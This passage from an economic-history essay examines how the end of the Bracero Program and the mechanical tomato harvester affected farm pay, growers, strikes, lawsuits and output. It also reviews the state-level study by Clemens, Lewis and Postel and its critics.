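Runsten and LeVeen's indexes, which start at 100 in 1960, compare tomato workers' pay with that of US farm workers in general after the braceros left.

| Year | Tomato harvest workers | US farm workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 104 | 113 |
| 1965 | 131 | 118 |
| 1967 | 135 | 139 |
| 1970 | 169 | 179 |
| 1976 | 293 | 292 |

Between 1964 and 1965 tomato workers' pay rose by 26 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for US farm workers. By 1970 that advantage had almost disappeared, because pay for both groups was about 60 per cent higher than in 1964. Prices rose by about a quarter over the same period, so tomato workers' real pay rose by roughly 30 per cent.

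The years in between fit the idea that the machine held pay down. From 1965 to 1967, as the share of the crop picked by machine rose from a fifth to four-fifths, tomato pay rose by 3 per cent while national farm pay rose by 18 per cent. Tomato pay then rose by 15 per cent in 1968, when the crop was more than 50 per cent larger than in 1967, so a big harvest could still push up pay after most of the picking jobs had gone.

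The comparison also depends on the starting year. Tomato pay had fallen behind before 1965, so part of that year's jump was catching up. From 1960 to 1976, pay in the two groups rose by almost exactly the same amount.

The mix of jobs in the tomato index also changed over time. In 1964 it covered mostly male pickers, and by 1970 it covered mostly female sorters, with some better-paid drivers and mechanics. If a farm replaced pickers on $1.65 with sorters on $1.40, average pay would fall by 15 per cent even if nobody's own rate changed. Adding a few skilled drivers would raise the average. We therefore can't tell from a rise in the index what happened to the earnings of someone who had picked tomatoes in 1965. Some of those pickers no longer had a job in tomatoes, so the index leaves out their lost earnings. Finding out whether the Bracero exclusion raised farm pay more widely requires a comparison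 between states.

### Fewer and larger growers

A harvester was a poor investment for a small grower. Runsten and LeVeen report that the first machines were designed to cover about 100 acres a season. William Sims, a tomato specialist at the university, advised beginners to plant about 125 acres per machine and experienced growers up to 200. But according to a survey by Thor and Mamer, 65 per cent of California's canning tomato growers had fewer than 100 acres of tomatoes in 1964.

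Smaller growers had fewer tons over which to spread the price of a harvester. A machine cost about $25,000, or about $5,900 a year if a grower paid for it over five years at 6 per cent interest. With a yield of 21 tons an acre, that is $2.80 a ton on 100 acres and $6.30 a ton on 45 acres. The extra $3.50 would cancel about half to two-thirds of the $5.41 to $7.47 a ton that growers are supposed to have saved by mechanizing. Charlton, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, also attribute the concentration of tomato growing to large farms' ability to spread a fixed cost over more acres.

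Faster machines later raised the minimum acreage. Sims also warned that rows shorter than 600 feet seriously reduced efficiency, which favoured districts with large, uniform fields. Almost all the industry's growth after mechanization was on large, newly irrigated farms in the southern Central Valley rather than in the older tomato districts further north. By 1974 one company, Andco Farms, was growing 17,000 acres of tomatoes, about 7 per cent of the California crop.

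The number of growers who gave up is much less certain. The usual figure is a fall from about 4,000 growers to 600. Science for the People, citing Friedland and Barton, states that within ten years the university's scientists "unwittingly forced" 85 per cent of the state's 4,000 growers out of the business. FERN, a food and environment news organization, more recently gave a similar figure, 80 per cent. Yet Thor and Mamer's survey lists only 1,072 growers in 1964, before the rush to buy harvesters.

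The acreage figures help explain the difference. Science for the People puts the average planting before mechanization at 45 acres. Four thousand growers with 45 acres each would have planted 180,000 acres, close to the 177,200 harvested in 1962 but far above the 143,000 harvested in 1964. So the larger count may be for 1962, a year of unusually heavy planting. Many growers did not plant tomatoes every year, and some probably dropped out when acreage fell. But if the number of growers did fall from 4,000 to 1,072 in two years, the harvester can't have been the reason, because hardly anyone was using it.

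The two sources more likely counted different things. If each grower in the survey had the middle acreage of their size class, and the very largest had 700 acres, the 1,072 growers would account for about 116,000 of the 143,000 acres in 1964. Another 2,900 growers would have had to share the remaining 27,000 acres, about nine acres each. The figure of 4,000 could include many people with very small plantings, it could be a count of landowners or contracts instead of farm businesses, or it could be wrong.

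The figure of 600 growers is also hard to reconcile with the 1975 acreage. Science for the People says the remaining growers planted an average of 350 acres. At that average, 600 growers fits the roughly 219,000 acres harvested in 1973, but the 299,000 acres harvested in 1975 would have required about 850.

Measured from the 1964 survey, the number of growers fell by between a fifth and just under half, and the average planting grew from about 133 acres to about 350. Tomato growing clearly became more concentrated, but the survey doesn't support the claim that the harvester drove more than 3,000 growers out of business. The net figures could still leave out a good deal of hardship, since new growers in the south may have replaced small northern ones who gave up.

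Production also became concentrated in California, whose share of US canning tomatoes rose from 48 per cent in 1950–52 to over 83 per cent in 1976–79, according to Brandt and French. The eastern states' share fell from 27 per cent to a little over 4 per cent, and the Midwest's from 19 to 10 per cent. Because the national crop had roughly doubled, the Midwest was still growing about as many tons as before, but the eastern crop had shrunk by about two-thirds. Job estimates for California leave out the harvest and cannery work that eastern states lost. The harvester was probably not the only cause of the shift, because higher yields also helped California. But the state's share was still around half in the early 1960s, and most of the increase came after growers mechanized.

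### Could the winners have paid the losers?

To judge whether the harvester was worth its cost to society as a whole, Schmitz and Seckler compared the savings from machine harvesting with public and private spending on research and development. They found a gross return of around 1,000 per cent, or about ten dollars of benefit for each dollar spent.

They then deducted the wages that displaced workers had lost. This follows a standard test in welfare economics, which counts a change as an improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually do so. Schmitz and Seckler concluded that the return would still have been very favourable if displaced workers had been compensated for their lost wages. The workers received no compensation, and because the pickers had no organization, nobody demanded it for them.

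The net return depends on how much the displaced workers lost. Schmitz and Seckler put the harvest work displaced in 1973 at about 19.5 million hours, worth about $32 million at the hand pickers' average of $1.65 an hour. The harvester's saving of $5.41 to $7.47 a ton would have been $26 million to $36 million on that year's crop. If none of the displaced workers had found other work, compensating them fully would have used up most or all of the saving. A very favourable net return therefore seems to require that they soon found other jobs, and nobody measured whether they did.

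Consumers were among the main winners. Brandt and French estimate that without the harvester, canners' prices for tomato products would have been 5 to 15 per cent higher, and by 1983 they considered consumers the main beneficiaries in the long run. Science for the People disputed this, pointing out that the retail price of canned tomatoes had risen by 111 per cent since 1964, compared with 76 per cent for processed fruit and vegetables generally. The price might have risen even further with hand picking, but these figures suggest that shoppers would not have noticed much of a saving. Growers kept less of the gain than one might expect, because the inflation-adjusted price they received per ton fell by a fifth between 1964 and 1970.

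Compensation would have been hard to organize even with the political will. Most of the 1964 pickers had gone back to Mexico, and Charlton and colleagues note that most of the people who lost out were never identified. Art Torres, a California legislator, later proposed taxing harvest machines and their output to pay for unemployment benefits, training and job placement. The United Farm Workers union supported the bill, but the legislature shelved it in 1977.

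### The lawsuit against the University of California

The dispute then turned to the public money behind the research. In 1977 the California Assembly added a condition to the university's budget requiring reports on the social impact of research that displaced workers. The university argued that this threatened researchers' freedom of inquiry, and the legislature removed the condition after intense lobbying.

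In 1979 the California Agrarian Action Project, one of the groups behind the *Science for the People* article, and a number of farm workers sued the university. Their lawyers, from California Rural Legal Assistance, argued that the university's research improperly favoured large farms, food processors and machinery makers at the expense of small farmers and workers. The tomato harvester was their leading example. *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that they said it had put 18,000 farm workers out of work and 3,500 growers out of business. The first number is puzzling, because 18,000 was Friedland and Barton's count of the workers who still had harvest jobs in 1972, and the Project itself had earlier put the loss at 32,000. The second number has the same weakness as the claim about 4,000 growers.

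Around this time, according to Runsten and LeVeen (1981), the US Secretary of Agriculture abruptly cancelled all federal funds for research on labour-saving technology in California. The state paid for most of this research, but the decision raised the possibility that the state would cut its funding too.

The lawsuit lasted ten years. The plaintiffs accused some of the university's regents of holding interests in companies that benefited from its research, and argued that using public funds to help private producers was an illegal gift. They dropped these and other claims, or the court dismissed them, until the only one left concerned the Hatch Act of 1887, which provides federal money for agricultural research at state experiment stations.

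In November 1987 Judge Raymond Marsh of the Alameda County Superior Court ruled for the plaintiffs. He held that the act required the university to give "primary consideration" to small family farmers, and gave it 90 days to draw up a plan. Only about $4 million a year of the university's $116 million agricultural research programme came from federal funds, but that money supported 528 of its 1,327 projects. The university's lawyers said the ruling would politicize research, and the university appealed.

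On 25 May 1989 the California Court of Appeal reversed the judgment. In *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California*, three judges agreed that neither the Hatch Act nor its legislative history mentions the small family farmer. The Department of Agriculture, which administers the act, had approved the university's procedures and did not require the university to assess how research would affect particular groups. Congress had passed separate legislation when it wanted research to help small farms. The judges added that "the judiciary is not the forum to debate national farm policy".

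The courts never decided whether the harvester had harmed workers or small growers. The trial court ruled for the plaintiffs, but it did not find that Hatch Act money had paid for research that injured anyone. The campaign may still have influenced the university. FERN credits the failed lawsuit with leading to funding for local and, later, sustainable food programmes.

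## Tomato machines adopted after strikes: electronic sorting and Ohio

The women who sorted tomatoes on California's harvesters kept most of that work for about ten years. Growers then bought electronic sorters, soon after a series of strikes and a new labour law had strengthened the farm workers' union. In Ohio, where much of the crop was still picked by hand, canners pushed growers to adopt harvesters after a strike in 1978. Writers who sided with the unions concluded that employers had mechanized to defeat organizing.

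A strike fits the definition of a labour shortage, but it can happen without a scarcity of workers. These two episodes therefore help to show whether employers mechanize when workers are plentiful but organized.

### The California strikes of 1974

In 1974 the United Farm Workers (UFW), led by Cesar Chavez, began organizing tomato workers in northern California. The price of canning tomatoes had doubled in two years, and according to Science for the People, thousands of workers signed union cards hoping for better pay. In August the union struck growers around Stockton. The strike spread south and west, and in September another 500 workers walked out in Yolo County.

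Growers offered 50 cents more an hour to draw workers away from the strike. The harvest ended with the higher pay in place but no union contracts.

The following year California passed the Agricultural Labor Relations Act, which gave farm workers the right to organize unions. During the election campaigns that followed, tomato growers raised pay above $3.00 an hour, but most workers on about 20 ranches still voted for the UFW. Workers at Andco Farms, a giant tomato grower, rejected the union by 373 votes to 290. A hearing officer then found that Andco had fired at least eight workers for supporting the union, and recommended a new election.

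### How the electronic sorter worked

The electronic sorter used infrared light and colour sensors to tell green tomatoes from ripe ones. On more recent machines, blasts of air help separate ripe tomatoes from green ones and dirt (Huffman, Choices, 2012).

The electronic sorter worked well early in the harvest, when most of the rejects were green. Later, most were overripe or rotten, and growers still needed people to spot them. Science for the People reports that migrants who used to get eight weeks of work now got one or two. In 1976 Flavio Martinez, the former bracero who had become a sorter, went back to the ranch where he had worked for eight years. The foreman had no job for him, because the ranch was cutting its sorting crew from 20 people to 5.

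Runsten and LeVeen report that electronic sorters handled 19 per cent of the crop in 1976, about 35 per cent in 1977 and virtually all of it by about 1980. They also say that the sorters, unlike the first harvester, created no offsetting jobs. The harvester had helped California expand its crop and had created the sorting jobs that the electronic sorters removed. California already grew more than four-fifths of the country's canning tomatoes, so it had little production left to take from other states. It also had a glut, and growers left 1.8 million tons to rot in 1976.

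Runsten and LeVeen cite an estimated loss of 12,000 to 14,000 jobs. That is about half the harvest workforce, which The Nation's *The Farm Workers' Next Battle* puts at 27,000 in 1976. Science for the People gives a projected loss of 24,000 jobs, from the state Assembly's research office. This seems too high, since it would leave only about 3,000 people to drive and repair the machines and do the remaining sorting.

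Claims about the first year are also doubtful. Science for the People estimates that sorters replaced 5,000 workers in 1976, and The Nation reports an official projection of at least 7,500. Total harvest work fell by 23 per cent that year, but the crop shrank by 30 per cent, so work per ton rose from 0.035 work-weeks to 0.039. Many of the people who couldn't find work in 1976 may have lost it because there were fewer tomatoes to harvest.

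### Were growers avoiding the union or saving money?

Some growers said openly that they wanted to avoid the union. Bernell Harlan grew 800 acres of tomatoes in Yolo County, and many of his 155 employees had joined the 1974 strike. He fitted electronic sorters to his five harvesters and kept only 44 workers. Harlan admitted that electronic sorting cost more than hand sorting, but said it let him "get rid of the trouble makers". At another farm, Kline Ranches, contract talks with the UFW broke down in 1977 over one major issue, the company's wish to be free to mechanize without negotiating.

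Science for the People, which reports both cases, was campaigning against the machines and presumably chose examples that supported its campaign. Barnett and colleagues agree that harvest mechanization had prevented unionization, but add that growers adopt such machines only when the savings are substantial.

A rough calculation suggests that Harlan's claim about cost could be true of his farm but not of most. Electronic sorters were priced from $50,000. A grower who paid off a $50,000 machine over five years at 6 per cent interest would spend about $11,900 a year. If it replaced 15 workers who each earned $2.75 an hour, it saved about $41 an hour and covered its annual cost after roughly 290 hours, ignoring repairs. That takes about four weeks at the 70 to 84 hours a week that Martinez worked. A grower with an eight-week harvest would save money even after calling the workers back for the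 last fortnight, but one with a short harvest might not.

The result depends heavily on pay, which had risen quickly. The figures below come from Runsten and LeVeen, and both pay indexes start at 100 in 1960.

| Year | Price per ton | Tomato workers' pay | US farm workers' pay | Crop sorted electronically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | $28.00 | 178 | 197 | – |
| 1973 | $35.00 | 233 | 215 | – |
| 1974 (strikes) | $56.80 | 235 | 247 | – |
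| 1975 (labour law) | $55.60 | 270 | 267 | – |
| 1976 | $47.40 | 293 | 292 | 19% |

Tomato workers' pay rose by 65 per cent between 1972 and 1976. At 1972 pay, the same sorter would have taken about 475 hours, or more than six weeks, to cover its cost. So higher pay could have turned the sorter from a doubtful purchase into a good one for many growers, whatever they thought of the union.

Nearly half of that rise came in 1973, the year before the strikes. Tomato workers' pay rose by 31 per cent that year, compared with 9 per cent for all US farm workers. The most likely reason is that growers were expanding. They harvested 22 per cent more acres in 1973 than in 1972, and 67 per cent more by 1975.

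Organizing probably explains part of the later increase. In 1974 tomato pay rose by only 1 per cent while consumer prices rose by about 11 per cent, so workers' real pay fell just as growers' prices soared. Pay then rose by 15 per cent in 1975, which fits the 50-cent raise growers conceded late in the previous harvest and the further increases they offered during the union elections. The index rose again in 1976, which is harder to explain because Science for the People says growers cut sorters' pay by 25 cents that year. It possibly rose because better-paid drivers and mechanics made up more of the workforce as sorters lost their jobs.

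Union pressure and higher labour costs are therefore hard to treat as rival explanations. The UFW won some grape pickers a 40 per cent raise in 1966, according to the Center for Immigration Studies (2024), a think tank that favours lower immigration. If higher pay leads growers to buy machines, a union can cause mechanization by winning raises. Harlan's case suggests another motive, since he says he paid extra to choose his workforce. A grower might also value protection against a strike at the seasonal peak more than the wages saved.

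Labour scarcity explains much less, because growers seem to have had no trouble finding workers. The harvest workforce grew from 18,000 in 1972 to 27,000 in 1976, although there was slightly less work to do. If the counts are right, the average worker's season shrank from more than eleven weeks to about seven.

Workers were not scarce in California farming more generally, either. Unauthorized migration from Mexico had continued after the Bracero Program ended. *Labor-Intensive Agriculture*, published in Scientific American in 1983, describes a fruit and vegetable industry that relied increasingly on unauthorized immigrants and was postponing mechanization. According to another Center for Immigration Studies report, progress in harvest mechanization stalled after 1980, partly because farm workers were so plentiful. Tomato growers bought sorters while other growers were putting off machines,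 but the tomato growers had a head start because they could fit the sorters to harvesters they already owned.

The sorter handled almost a fifth of the crop in the second harvest after the strikes, so engineers had almost certainly begun work on it before them. Electronic components were also getting cheaper during the 1970s, and growers might have bought sorters by 1980 without any strikes. By then even growers who had never faced a strike were using them, perhaps because the machines saved money, or perhaps because these growers feared the union too. Statewide figures can't settle whether the strikes sped up adoption. It would help to know whether growers whose workers had struck or voted for the UFW bought sorters sooner than their neighbours did.

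### The Ohio strike of 1978

Four supporters of the Ohio farm workers' union, writing in Science for the People's *Special Issue on Food, Agriculture & Agribusiness* (1979), describe a tomato industry in which ketchup came from machine-picked tomatoes and juice from hand-picked ones. The tomatoes bred for machines had tough skins and mealy flesh, which made poor juice. Runsten and LeVeen therefore go too far in writing that Ohio farmers had never adopted the harvester before their own labour dispute, which they explain partly by the farmers' tomatoes going into juice and soup instead of ketchup and paste.

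About 10,000 migrants, mostly from Texas and Florida, picked Ohio's tomatoes. Their union, the Farm Labor Organizing Committee (FLOC), won contracts with individual growers in the early 1970s but found that the growers could offer little. Canners' contracts fixed the price per ton, and *Campbell Soup in Hot Water with Organized Labor* explains that this price limited what a grower could pay. Vandermeer (1981), in *Agricultural Research and Social Conflict*, adds that small growers facing higher labour costs often switched to another crop, and the canners signed up other growers.

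FLOC therefore decided to bargain with the canners. In August 1978 it led more than 2,000 workers out of the fields, and it later focused on the farms that supplied Campbell's and Libby's. It wanted 35 cents for a 33-pound hamper instead of about 24, and a place in the annual negotiations between canners and growers. Union supporters estimated that 10 to 30 per cent of the crop rotted. Some growers offered as much as 50 cents a hamper, more than the union had asked for, but the strikers held out for a contract that the canners would sign too. So higher pay alone would not have ended this shortage, although the pickers were available and willing to work under such a contract.

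Within a month Libby's had assembled a giant evaporator at its plant in Leipsic, Ohio. An evaporator boils tomatoes down to a paste, and the canner can add water later to make juice. If the process worked, Libby's could make juice as well as ketchup from machine-picked fruit and would no longer need hand pickers. Ruben Peterson, a field supervisor at the plant, said management was pressing its researchers to perfect the process by the spring of 1979 because of "labor problems".

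Campbell's went further and ordered all its growers to mechanize in 1979, according to Cort's 1981 article *Down on the farm*. The company refused to negotiate with FLOC, saying it would be "improper and presumptuous" to come between growers and their workers. That argument is hard to reconcile with ordering growers to replace those workers.

### How far the strike explains Ohio's machines

Most accounts of the dispute come from the union's side. People who had worked with FLOC wrote the 1979 article, Runsten and LeVeen rely on that article for Ohio, and Cort was urging readers to join a boycott of Campbell's. Multinational Monitor's *Farmworkers Continue Strike Against Campbell's and Liby's* (1983) states that the strike sped up mechanization and concentrated production among the largest growers, but gives no figures. Peterson's remark is better evidence because he worked for a company and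 had no obvious reason to help the union.

But the canners had wanted machines long before 1978, and the strike seems to have sped up a change they had already chosen. At a symposium at Purdue University in 1966, a Heinz manager told growers, canners and researchers that mechanization was "the only choice" if the industry was to keep expanding. Vandermeer counts about 60 researchers at three Midwestern universities who had worked on mechanization over 15 years. Between 1971 and 1977 a tank manufacturer, Bishopric Products, gave two Purdue researchers $83,910 to develop bulk storage for tomato concentrate, which would help canners cope with the rush of fruit from a machine harvest. Libby's had probably planned its change already too, since it could hardly have designed, ordered and assembled a large evaporator in a month.

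FLOC directed its strike at Campbell's and Libby's, so growers who supplied Heinz and Hunt's could serve as a comparison. If Campbell's growers mechanized much faster than Heinz's growers of similar size, the strike would be the likely reason. None of these accounts gives the figures needed to check this.

The pay figures for Ohio are too uncertain to show whether workers were scarce. Campbell's cited a Labor Department average of $4.32 an hour for 1978, while FLOC cited a survey by a Quaker organization that found $1.96. FLOC argued that the official figure covered only the peak weeks and that a whole family's earnings were often recorded as one person's pay.

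The dispute with Campbell's ended in 1986 with a three-way contract between the company, its growers and the union. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ohio Contract Could Revolutionize Farm-Labor Relations* (1989) reports that harvest pay under the contract rose from about $3.95 an hour to $4.50, and that Campbell's reimbursed growers for the extra cost. Evidently growers still employed some harvest workers despite the order to mechanize. Farm size may be one reason. In 1978 some of Libby's growers had only five acres of tomatoes, while a harvester needed at least 40 to pay for itself, and Pik Rite, one manufacturer of machines for smaller Midwestern farms, began selling tomato harvesters only in 1986. By 1989 FLOC's agreements covered less than a tenth of the region's tomato acreage, and a Heinz grower doubted that Heinz would be eager to follow Campbell's.

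## The end of the Bracero Program compared across states and crops

Comparing states can help show what would have happened to farm pay if the braceros had stayed, which can't be learned from California's tomato fields alone. Braceros did about a third of the seasonal farm work in some states and none in others, and the program ended for all states on the same day. If losing braceros raised farm pay, pay should have risen faster in states that relied on them, such as Texas, than in states that had none, such as Vermont.

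The main purpose of the exclusion was to raise farm workers' pay. President Kennedy said in 1961 that the programme was clearly harming the pay and job prospects of American farm workers. He relied on a report that the Labor Department had commissioned in 1959, but the report had little direct evidence on pay. According to the report, US farm wages rose by 14 per cent between 1953 and 1958, while domestic workers' pay stayed flat or fell in three-fifths of the cases examined in areas with Mexican workers. The report did not name those areas.

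The evidence offered afterwards was no better. In 1966 Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz credited the exclusion of braceros with creating tens of thousands of jobs for Americans, because domestic seasonal employment had risen in California, Michigan and Texas. A Senate report cited higher farm wages in California, Arizona and Texas, although its figures showed similar increases in dozens of states that had lost no braceros. The economists Lamar Jones and James Christian had predicted in 1965 that faster mechanization would almost completely cancel any effect on pay.

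### Lining up the states

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) made the first systematic comparison in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*. The government had published bracero numbers at the time, but nobody had since compiled them for a large number of states. The economists collected them from printed records in archives around Washington and in two presidential libraries. Counts of seasonal workers and farm wage rates came from government surveys, which 20,000 to 25,000 farmers typically answered by post.

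The study sorted 46 states into groups by how much each had depended on braceros in 1955. The number of states in the second and third groups comes from *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

| Dependence on braceros | States | Braceros' share of seasonal farm workers |
|---|---|---|
| High | Arizona, Arkansas, California, New Mexico, South Dakota, Texas | about a third |
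| Low | 17 states | 3–4% |
| None | 23 states | 0% |

The formal test uses each state's own share instead of these groups. It splits the logarithm of pay in a given state and quarter into three parts, plus an error:

log pay = state's usual level + national level that quarter + *γ* × (bracero share in 1955, counted only from 1965)

The state's usual level accounts for lasting differences between states, such as California's higher wages, and the national level accounts for anything that moved farm pay everywhere, such as inflation. *γ* measures how much more pay rose after 1964 in states that had used more braceros. If *γ* is 0.4, pay in a state where braceros were 30 per cent of seasonal workers rises about 12 per cent more than in a state that had none. The method assumes that pay in all the states would have moved in parallel if the braceros had stayed.

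### How farms could lose workers without pay rising

Clemens and colleagues modelled a farm region to decide what size of effect to look for. The region uses land, labour and equipment, and sells its crop at a price it can't influence. They considered three cases that differ in how much growers can adjust.

In the first case growers change nothing. They have the same land and equipment as before and fewer people to work with, so each remaining worker becomes more valuable. The rise in log pay for each unit of the workforce lost is roughly

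*s*<sub>K</sub>*s*<sub>L</sub> / (*s*<sub>L</sub> + *s*<sub>T</sub>) × 1/*μ* + *s*<sub>T</sub> / (*s*<sub>L</sub> + *s*<sub>T</sub>) × 1/*σ*

Here *s*<sub>K</sub>, *s*<sub>L</sub> and *s*<sub>T</sub> are the shares of farm income that go to equipment, to labour, and to land and materials combined. Estimates for post-war US farming put them at 0.54, 0.39 and 0.07. *μ* and *σ* measure how easily growers can substitute one input for another, and both are set at 1.6. The first half of the formula comes to about 0.29 and the second to about 0.10, or roughly 0.4 together, which gives the 12 per cent rise in a state that loses 30 per cent of its workers.

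In the second case, growers can buy or sell equipment of the kind they already use, so the first half of the formula no longer applies and the predicted rise falls to about 3 per cent.

The third case adds a machine that needs fewer workers per acre, and here pay may not rise at all. A hypothetical tomato district has 1,000 acres and 70 workers. Picking 100 acres by hand takes ten workers. A machine harvests the same area with four, but costs $360 a week more to run than hand-picking equipment. Because the machine saves six workers, the two methods cost the same when each worker earns $60 a week. The district then loses 21 workers, or 30 per cent.

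| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 70 | 49 |
| Acres picked by hand | 500 | 150 |
| Acres picked by machine | 500 | 850 |
| Weekly pay | $60 | $60 |

If pay rose to $65, a grower could switch 100 acres to the machine and save $390 in wages for $360 in extra costs. Growers would keep switching and letting workers go until pay fell back to $60. Pay can rise above $60 only when fewer than 40 workers are left, because machines are then harvesting every acre. Economists call the range in which growers use both methods the cone of diversification.

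Some crops have no such machine. Pay for harvesting them can rise only until growers do better by planting something else or leaving the land idle, so the model also predicts that output will fall most in these crops.

The braceros' departure leaves the district's other workers no worse off than before. Without the machine, though, they would have been better off, because growers would have had to bid against one another for the 49 workers who were left.

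### What happened to pay and jobs

Inflation-adjusted farm wages followed similar paths in the high- and low-dependence states before and after 1964. After 1964, wages in both groups rose more slowly than in the states that had never had braceros. The estimates of *γ* are slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Clemens and colleagues can reject the 12 per cent prediction at the 1 per cent significance level, and the 3 per cent prediction at the 1 per cent level for hourly wages and the 5 per cent level for daily wages.

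Domestic workers did not gain jobs either. Their seasonal employment was a little above trend in the high-dependence states from 1964 to 1966, the increase Wirtz had noticed, but it was also above trend in the states without braceros. Clemens and colleagues found no effect on local workers, migrants from within the state or migrants from other states.

This result doesn't show how many Americans would have done the work for higher pay, though growers could take it as proof that they would not do it. Two years after the exclusion, economists at the Department of Agriculture wrote that neither growers nor the state employment service had managed to recruit people for the braceros' old jobs. But if pay in the bracero states rose no faster than elsewhere, growers were giving people little reason to take those jobs. The result is what one would expect if growers had found it cheaper to buy machines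 or plant less than to raise pay.

Domestic seasonal employment did not fall measurably faster in the states that lost the most braceros, so on this evidence the new machines mainly took over work that braceros had done. This supports part of the shortage argument at the level of whole states. But the machines may still have prevented a pay rise, and some domestic workers may have lost jobs in one crop while others found jobs elsewhere, which a state total would not show.

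### Did other workers replace the braceros?

One explanation for flat pay is that the braceros, or other Mexicans, kept working without papers. The survey of seasonal workers could not have shown this because it left out unauthorized workers.

Mexico's own records make it unlikely that many braceros stayed behind. In 1963, 189,528 braceros left Mexico and 188,512 returned. In 1964, slightly more returned than left. New arrivals could still have replaced the braceros, but Clemens and colleagues' longer draft from January 2017 shows that arrests of Mexicans at the border barely rose over the next few years, even though the Border Patrol had slightly more staff. Kim, Castillo and Rutledge (2023), in *Domestic Farm Employment and the H-2A Visa Program*, date the large inflow of unauthorized workers to the 1970s.

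Clemens and colleagues also examined counts of all hired farm workers, whatever their legal status. The counts are consistent with total employment falling by one for every bracero who left, which would mean that nobody replaced them. They call this test suggestive because the counts are missing for 11 of the 46 states. Arrest figures are imperfect too, since they depend on where officers look. But replacing most of the braceros within a year would have taken well over 100,000 new workers, and that many probably could not have arrived without more arrests. Unauthorized migration is a better explanation for low farm pay after 1970 than for the lack of a pay rise in 1965.

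### Earlier trends and spillovers

Clemens and colleagues estimated year by year how the bracero states differed from the others, and found no significant trend in the wage gap before 1965. They did find an earlier trend in employment, but it disappears when they compare only states that had some braceros, and the result for employment stays much the same. Allowing each state its own steady trend also makes little difference.

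Some of the effect on pay could also have come before 1965, because growers were already losing braceros and the wage rule dates from 1962. Clemens and colleagues reran the comparison with 1962 as the first year of the exclusion and got much the same results. They also looked at changes in bracero numbers within each state while the programme was running. Farm pay did not tend to rise when the number of braceros fell. If anything, pay fell too, although good harvests could have raised both pay and the demand for braceros.

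A comparison between states also fails if the exclusion affected the states that had no braceros. Growers in Vermont, for example, might have kept pay low by threatening to bring braceros in, and the exclusion would then have raised pay there too. That threat would have been more believable in states that already had a few braceros, but the results are similar whether the comparison group is states with no braceros or states with a few.

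Crop prices are harder to rule out, because the model assumes that a state's output does not affect them. If California and Texas grew fewer vegetables and prices rose, farms elsewhere would have had a reason to hire more people and pay them more. Pay would then have risen in both groups of states, and a comparison between them would have understated the increase.

### Critics and re-analyses

Kaestner (2020), in *Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms*, argued that the data were too poor to detect an effect reliably and called the original paper's conclusion "tentative at best". Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2020) replied in *Comment on Kaestner* that he had not reanalysed their data, although the data and code were public, and that he had overlooked checks already in their original paper. They also said he had offered no evidence for a wave of illegal migration in 1965. Nor, they said,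 had he presented evidence that the exclusion had raised pay or employment, so both sides apparently agreed that there was none.

That reply doesn't fully answer him. If the data can't pick up an effect, it is no surprise that nobody has found one.

The wage survey has weaknesses that matter here. It recorded farmers' reports of the going hourly or daily rates for hired labour in their area, but many pickers earned piece rates. It also covered hired farm workers in general, whereas the bracero share is a share of seasonal workers only. If seasonal workers made up half of a state's hired labour, and braceros were 30 per cent of those seasonal workers, the state would have lost only 15 per cent of its hired workers. The predicted pay rises would then be 6 and 1.5 per cent instead of 12 and 3. The wage data would still rule out the 6 per cent rise, but perhaps not the 1.5 per cent one.

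The estimates could also be biased upward. If farmers reported an average wage that included braceros, and braceros earned less than other workers, removing them would have raised the average without anyone getting a raise. Clemens and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as an upper limit on any actual wage increase.

Collins, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) published the first independent re-analysis, *A Reproducibility Assessment of "Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy"*. They reproduced the main results from the original data and code. They then changed the year used to measure dependence on braceros, applied a newer statistical method for treatments that vary in strength, and handled missing employment figures differently. They found no compelling grounds to challenge the original findings, but the ranges of uncertainty were wide, and they caution against concluding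 that the effect was precisely zero.

A large, lasting pay rise across the bracero states now looks very unlikely. A small one remains possible.

### Why tomato pay jumped anyway

In 1965, tomato workers' pay rose over 20 percentage points more than US farm pay. This need not contradict the state comparison, because the two results cover different workers and different lengths of time.

Braceros had made up almost nine-tenths of tomato workers at the seasonal peak, a much larger share than in any state's entire farm workforce. If tomato workers made up a tenth of a state's hired labour, a 20 per cent jump in their pay would raise the state average by about 2 per cent. Some of the 1965 tomato pickers may also have come from other crops, in which case tomato growers could have raised pay without adding anyone to California's farm workforce. In 1967 the agricultural economist Varden Fuller noted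 with surprise that California farm wages had risen at almost the same rate as the national average in both 1965 and 1966.

The jump was also brief, and most of the gain relative to other farm workers had disappeared by 1967. The state comparison averages over all the years after 1964, so a gain that lasted a year or two would barely show up in it.

The model can explain both the jump in tomato pay and its end if growers need time to get machines. Growers without a harvester in 1965 had to pay more for scarce pickers, and the pressure on pay eased as growers switched to machines. Tomato pay is therefore some of the best evidence for the process Clemens and colleagues describe, though it also shows that workers could gain while growers waited for machines.

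### Machines for some crops, smaller harvests for others

Clemens and colleagues tested the rest of their explanation by looking at what growers did. For tomatoes, they compared California with Ohio, the only other state for which they could find yearly figures on machine harvesting. Growers in both states could have bought harvesters before 1965. California's growers rushed to adopt them once the braceros left, but machine harvesting made no comparable jump in Ohio, which the exclusion hardly affected.

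This is what one would expect if losing the braceros caused the rush. But Ohio is a poor guide to what California would have done if it had kept its braceros, because the two states' farms, canneries and tomatoes were so different. Ohio growers might have kept picking by hand even if they had lost their workers in 1965.

The evidence on output is broader. Clemens and colleagues tested whether harvests of nine important bracero crops fell more after 1964 in states that had depended more on braceros.

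| Crop | Machine available in 1964? | Output in bracero states, relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes, cotton | Yes | Small, brief fall |
| Sugar beets | For part of the work | Larger, longer fall |
| Asparagus, fresh strawberries, lettuce, celery, pickling cucumbers | No | Large, lasting fall |
| Citrus | No | Fall began after 1962 |

The order matches the prediction almost exactly. It also supports growers' warnings that they would produce less without the braceros, at least for crops that still needed hand labour. Because these are relative declines, some of the lost production may have moved to other states.

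Clemens and colleagues say the evidence supports the explanation that machines and smaller harvests kept pay down, but does not rule out other explanations.

### Did machines end the programme?

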